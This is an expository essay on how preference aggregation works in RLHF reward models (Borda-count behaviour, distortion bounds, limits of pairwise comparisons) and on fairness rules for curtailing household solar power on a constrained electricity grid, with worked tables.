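Designers of an AI system who want to use a particular rule can run into three limits. The comparison the rule needs may be meaningless. It may be meaningful, but the data the system collects may not reveal it. Or the data may support several rules, so the designers have to choose between them on other grounds. All three limits matter for language models trained on people's judgements and for software that allocates electricity.

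### How comparisons become a reward

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a *reward model* to many such choices, which gives each answer a single number. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

The usual method assumes that an annotator picks answer y over answer z with probability

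σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and r is the reward. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. If 60% of annotators prefer y to z and there are no other answers, the gap has to be about 0.41.

The formula treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. When annotators really disagree, fitting a reward combines their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited data and a separate reward for every answer, the fitted reward ranks answers by the Borda count, an old voting rule. This rule orders answers by their average win rate, the share of annotators who prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

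The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, a small change in the reward of y can't improve the fit, so the average win rate that the model predicts for y must equal the one in the data. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so it must also have a higher average win rate in the data.

Roberts derived the Borda count as a utilitarian's best estimate from rankings alone, which gives the rule some justification. But it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, where C is a wordier copy of B. The Borda count selects B, but it would select A if C were removed.

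| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer A beats B by 60 to 40, but B gets the higher reward once C is added. Near copies are common because a language model generates the candidate answers, and the number of copies is largely accidental. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone then has to decide which answers count as close.

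Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the percentages as noise. The fitted reward then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so discarding the percentages changes the result by putting A first even when C is present.

Later training can magnify small differences. In the standard method, training would ideally multiply each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. If β is 10 and two answers start out equally likely, a 60:40 split among annotators becomes odds of about 58 to 1.

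Real reward models are also less flexible than the theorem assumes, because the same parameters determine the rewards of all answers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, as a result, a fitted reward can rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers. This violates even weak Pareto, although the annotators provided all the information needed to satisfy it.

### What a 50:50 split hides

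If annotators split evenly between y and z, they may all be indifferent, or half may prefer y and half z. The table shows one person from each half of the population, with utilities from an example by Halpern and colleagues.

| Population | Utilities in y | Utilities in z | Choices | Sum | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 50:50 | tie | tie | tie |
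| Divided | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | 50:50 | tie (4, 4) | y (4, 3) | y (2, 1) |

A developer needs to know which population this is to use the Nash product or leximin, but not to maximise the sum. Collecting more choices of the same kind won't distinguish the two populations, because both will keep splitting evenly.

Asking each person twice would help show how strong their preferences are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a utility gap of 1 between two options picks her favourite 73% of the time, so she gives the same answer twice about 61% of the time. An indifferent person repeats her answer only 50% of the time. But the developer has to know that both answers came from the same person, and developers typically don't keep that information.

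### One comparison per person, or two

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out how much each additional question reveals. They describe every answer by d features. Each person has a weight for each feature, and their utility from an answer is the weighted sum of its features. The squares of a person's weights add up to 1, so everyone's weight vector has the same length. They also assume that the developer can find two answers that differ in any chosen direction, for example a pair in which one answer is slightly more formal and much shorter than the other.

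One comparison per person is enough to find the average weights, and so the average utility of any answer. If we asked one person about differences in every direction and averaged the directions she likes, the result would point along her weights. This is because for each direction she likes that leans to one side of her weights, she also likes its mirror image on the other side, so the sideways parts cancel. The average would also have the same length for every person. We can therefore put each question to a different person, and the overall average will point along the population's average weights.

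The developer still can't see how opinion is spread. Suppose half of one population cares only about making answers more formal and the other half only about making them less formal. In a second population, people divide in the same way over length. Every comparison comes out 50:50 in both populations. A very formal answer would divide the first population and leave the second indifferent, but the developer can't tell which population she has.

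The developer can recover the whole distribution of weights from two comparisons per person. One graded question, which asks whether a person prefers one answer to another by at least a certain amount, is also enough for almost any choice of that amount.

The extra detail can require a lot of data. The number of people needed to estimate the average grows in proportion to d, and estimating the variance from two questions per person takes only slightly more people. Finer details of the distribution, which depend on higher powers of the weights, are harder to estimate. For the fourth power, the bound on the number of people needed grows with d² if each person answers four questions, but with (d + 1)¹⁴ if each answers two. With ten features (d = 10), these factors are 100 and about 380 trillion. A better method might need fewer people, and Ge and colleagues do not yet have a bound for graded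 questions.

The Nash product may require such details because it depends on the average logarithm of utility, which Ge and colleagues approximate using powers of utility. If the highest possible utility is four times the lowest, the first two powers give the average logarithm to within 0.04. If the highest is 100 times the lowest, getting within 0.01 may take about twenty powers.

The model also adds information that the choices do not contain. If people always pick the answer they prefer, their choices don't reveal a common unit of utility, so giving everyone weights of the same length is a stipulation, like the equal ranges in relative utilitarianism. The graded question requires "strongly prefer" to mean the same amount of utility for everyone, just as the health survey required a shared meaning of "good".

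The Nash product depends on a zero point, which is another stipulation. In the model, an answer has zero utility when all its features are zero, so the zero point depends on how the developer encodes answers. The developer could instead choose a benchmark, such as a refusal to answer, and measure everyone's gains from it. Without such a choice, comparisons provide at most gains and losses, which are enough to rank answers by the sum of utilities but not by a rule that depends on levels.

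A developer with the right information can still pick a bad rule. One of Ge and colleagues' objectives subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from average utility. A change can therefore count as bad under this objective even though some people gain and nobody loses, as it can under the similar rule for full comparability.

### When even the average is out of reach

Halpern and colleagues also report that comparisons do not determine average utility unless the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with its advantage in utility. This seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, who recover the average even when people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which is nonlinear.

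An example adapted from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, shows the difficulty:

| Population | Share choosing y | Average advantage of y |
|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer y by 1, and 30% prefer z by 10 | 51.2% | −2.3 |
| Everyone prefers y by 0.047 | 51.2% | 0.047 |

The fitted reward is higher for y in both cases, even though z has a much higher average utility in the first. If the minority preferred z by 100 instead of 10, the choices would hardly change, because they already pick z almost every time.

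The two results make different assumptions about people. With only two answers and no restriction on utilities, both populations are possible. Ge and colleagues give everyone weights of equal length, so nobody can care ten times as much as someone else about everything. One person can still care ten times as much as another about one pair of answers, but only by caring less about other differences, which the developer in their model could detect by asking about other directions. She recovers the average because she can ask about every direction and has assumed a common scale.

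If some people do have stronger preferences overall, the usual method gives them too little influence. Aouad and colleagues show this for the case where the differences between answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of individual people's weights, with each person weighted by the variance of their choices. People with stronger preferences choose more predictably, so they have less influence relative to the strength of their preferences. This variance is 0.25 for someone who picks each answer half the time, and about 0.01 for someone who picks one of them 99% of the time.

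Aouad and colleagues recover the correct ranking by assuming instead that people's departures from the average are symmetric, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. Their method selects the reward that agrees with as many individual choices as possible and ignores the size of the gaps. In simulations with artificial users modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of comparisons to 8%. But the symmetry assumption excludes the case in the table, where a majority with mild preferences faces a minority with strong ones, and a developer can't tell from the choices whether that case has occurred.

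### How much welfare can be lost

When the data don't determine the best policy, we can still measure how bad a rule's choice might be. *Distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the rule's choice achieves, in the worst case compatible with the data. A distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the welfare they could have had.

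Halpern and colleagues report bounds that Gölz and colleagues proved in 2025 for utilities between 0 and 1. The bounds depend on how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. If η measures this sharpness, someone whose utilities differ by t picks the better answer with probability σ(ηt). For large η:

- Any method that uses one comparison per person has a distortion of at least about η/2.
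- Standard reward learning, without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, has a distortion of at least about η and at most some multiple of η².
- *Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the lower limit of about η/2.

If η is 10, the best possible method can therefore guarantee only about a fifth of the achievable average utility, while standard reward learning can guarantee no more than about a tenth. These figures are rough because the bounds are precise only when η is very large. They also describe the worst case, and the 12% disagreement in the simulations suggests that typical losses may be much smaller.

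Distortion grows with η because hesitation is the main clue to how strongly people feel. When η is 10, someone picks the better answer 73% of the time if the utility gap is 0.1, but more than 99% of the time if the gap is 0.5 or 1. Sharper choices therefore make it harder to tell a moderate preference from a strong one. In Ge and colleagues' model, however, they make the average easier to estimate, because each person's strength of feeling is already fixed in that model.

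Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a majority of comparisons. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, it gives each answer a probability of 1/3. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium and doesn't maximise the Nash product. It makes better use of poor information about the sum, but it doesn't provide the information that an inequality-averse rule would need.

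### Sharing a crowded electricity grid

An automated system that allocates a physical resource can measure more than a language model's annotators reveal, but it still has to turn its measurements into welfare. Hall and colleagues return to the grid operator who can't accept all the solar power that households generate. They suppose that losing c kilowatts costs household i θᵢc, where θᵢ is its cost per kilowatt.

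For a small example, let two households be able to generate 4 and 10 kilowatts. The first lives further from the substation, so each kilowatt it feeds in strains the grid twice as much. If the operator accepts x₁ and x₂ kilowatts, the limit is

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 12.

The operator should choose a rule based on what it knows about the costs. If it knows θᵢ for each household, it can compare losses and minimise their sum. If the costs differ in unknown ways, it can use the Nash product, measuring each household's gain from a benchmark in which the grid accepts no power. If it can tell only who is worse off, Hall and colleagues recommend maximin. The table shows how much power the grid accepts from each of the two households under each rule.

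| Rule | Equal cost per kilowatt | First household's cost three times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of costs | (1, 10) | (4, 4) |
| Nash product | (3, 6) | (3, 6) |
| Maximin | (2, 8) | (2.8, 6.4) |

With equal costs, maximising the sum accepts the most power, 11 kilowatts, but almost all of it comes from the household near the substation. When the first household's cost triples, maximising the sum favours that household instead. The Nash product gives the same answer in both columns, so an operator can apply it without knowing the costs.

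The case for maximin is weaker. To apply it, the operator has to know when two households are equally badly off. In the second column, this happens when the first loses 1.2 kilowatts and the second loses 3.6. But if harm is proportional to the power lost, an operator who knows this also knows that losing a kilowatt harms the first household three times as much, and could minimise total harm instead. In this example, an operator who can compare levels of harm can also compare changes in harm, so they would need a moral reason to prefer maximin rather than an informational one.

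Hall and colleagues turn their approach into a procedure for engineers:

1. List the feasible outcomes and describe how each person's costs depend on them.
2. Decide which comparisons between people are justified, which narrows the choice of rule.
3. Set the remaining parameters, such as people's weights, the benchmark or the degree of inequality aversion, and give reasons for them.
4. Find the best outcome under the chosen rule, and publish the rule, its parameters and the comparisons it assumes.

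The last step seems the most useful because it gives a household something definite to dispute, such as the claim that its installation is like its neighbour's. The second step is harder than it looks, as the case of maximin shows.

The benchmark in the third step also affects the result. Suppose each household uses 2 kilowatts of its own power, and the operator measures gains only above that amount. The Nash product is then higher for (3.5, 5) than for (3, 6), which reverses their ranking. Hall and colleagues accept the resulting violation of independence if the benchmark has a clear meaning, such as no service at all.

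A well-chosen benchmark can make up for poor data. A household's first kilowatts replace electricity it would otherwise buy at a high price, while later ones earn only the export price, so its costs are not proportional to the power it loses. The operator can't see where the change occurs or how much the household values the money. But if the benchmark is zero exports, the household's gain above it is proportional to its exports. Multiplying a household's gains by a positive constant doesn't change which option has the highest Nash product, so the operator can apply the rule using meter readings, which households can't misreport, as long as every household exports some power.

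### The same information, different rules

*A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, which shares two authors with Hall and colleagues' paper, also assumes that the operator can't compare utilities between households, but it rejects the Nash product in favour of a rule that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. This rule moves each household the same fraction of the way from a fallback to its best possible outcome, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With a fallback of zero and the full 4 and 10 kilowatts as the best outcomes, the fraction is 2/3, so the operator accepts about (2.67, 6.67).

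The reason to prefer this rule is what happens when the grid improves. Suppose an upgrade changes the limit to 4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 20. Everything that was possible before still is, and the most each household can generate hasn't changed.

| Rule | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | (3, 6) | (2.5, 10) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (2.67, 6.67) | (3.08, 7.69) |

Under the Nash product, the first household loses half a kilowatt because of an upgrade that could have helped everyone. This could discourage households from supporting or paying for improvements. A defender of this rule can reply that the second household gains 67% while the first loses only 17%. The two sides agree about what the operator knows but disagree about whether a household should ever lose from an improvement.

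The two papers also justify equal curtailment in different ways. Hall and colleagues derive it from maximin, assuming that utility levels are comparable. *A Welfarist Perspective* derives it from the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule without comparing utilities, by setting each household's fallback at its full output minus the same number of kilowatts. But that choice of fallback treats equal losses of power as equally important. A designer who avoids comparing utilities can therefore still make the same value judgement when choosing the reference points.

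Designers sometimes choose a formula for technical reasons. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training language models to serve the joint welfare of the user and the model, uses a product formula partly because it makes training easier. That can be a sensible engineering reason, but it isn't evidence that the two scores lack a common unit. Designers who construct both scores could put them on one scale and then add them or maximise the lower one, so they need a separate reason to count only proportional gains, as the product does.

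### Decisions that repeat

A system that makes repeated allocations also has to combine welfare over time. Hall and colleagues give the example of a task that two agents must complete twice. Each time, the controller can give the task to one agent at a cost of 10 or split it at a cost of 8 to each. If the controller minimises the largest cost in each round, it splits the task both times, and each agent bears a total cost of 16. If it minimises the largest total cost, the agents take turns, and each bears a total of 10. The information about costs is the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide whether fairness applies to each round or to the whole period.

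Taking turns can fail when a controller keeps revising its plan. Many controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first step, and then make a new plan. In Hall and colleagues' simulation of household electricity, one such plan used maximin over the whole period, giving one household no grid power at first and compensating it later. The controller can postpone that compensation each time it makes a new plan, so the household may never get any power.

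Another of their simulations reduced the capacity of a power line. In the plans, maximin and the Nash product spread the resulting costs across all households, while the sum left nearly all of them with the households behind the line. But when the controller ran, maximin put a larger burden on the worst-affected household than the sum did, and it raised total costs by 13%, compared with 4% for the Nash product.
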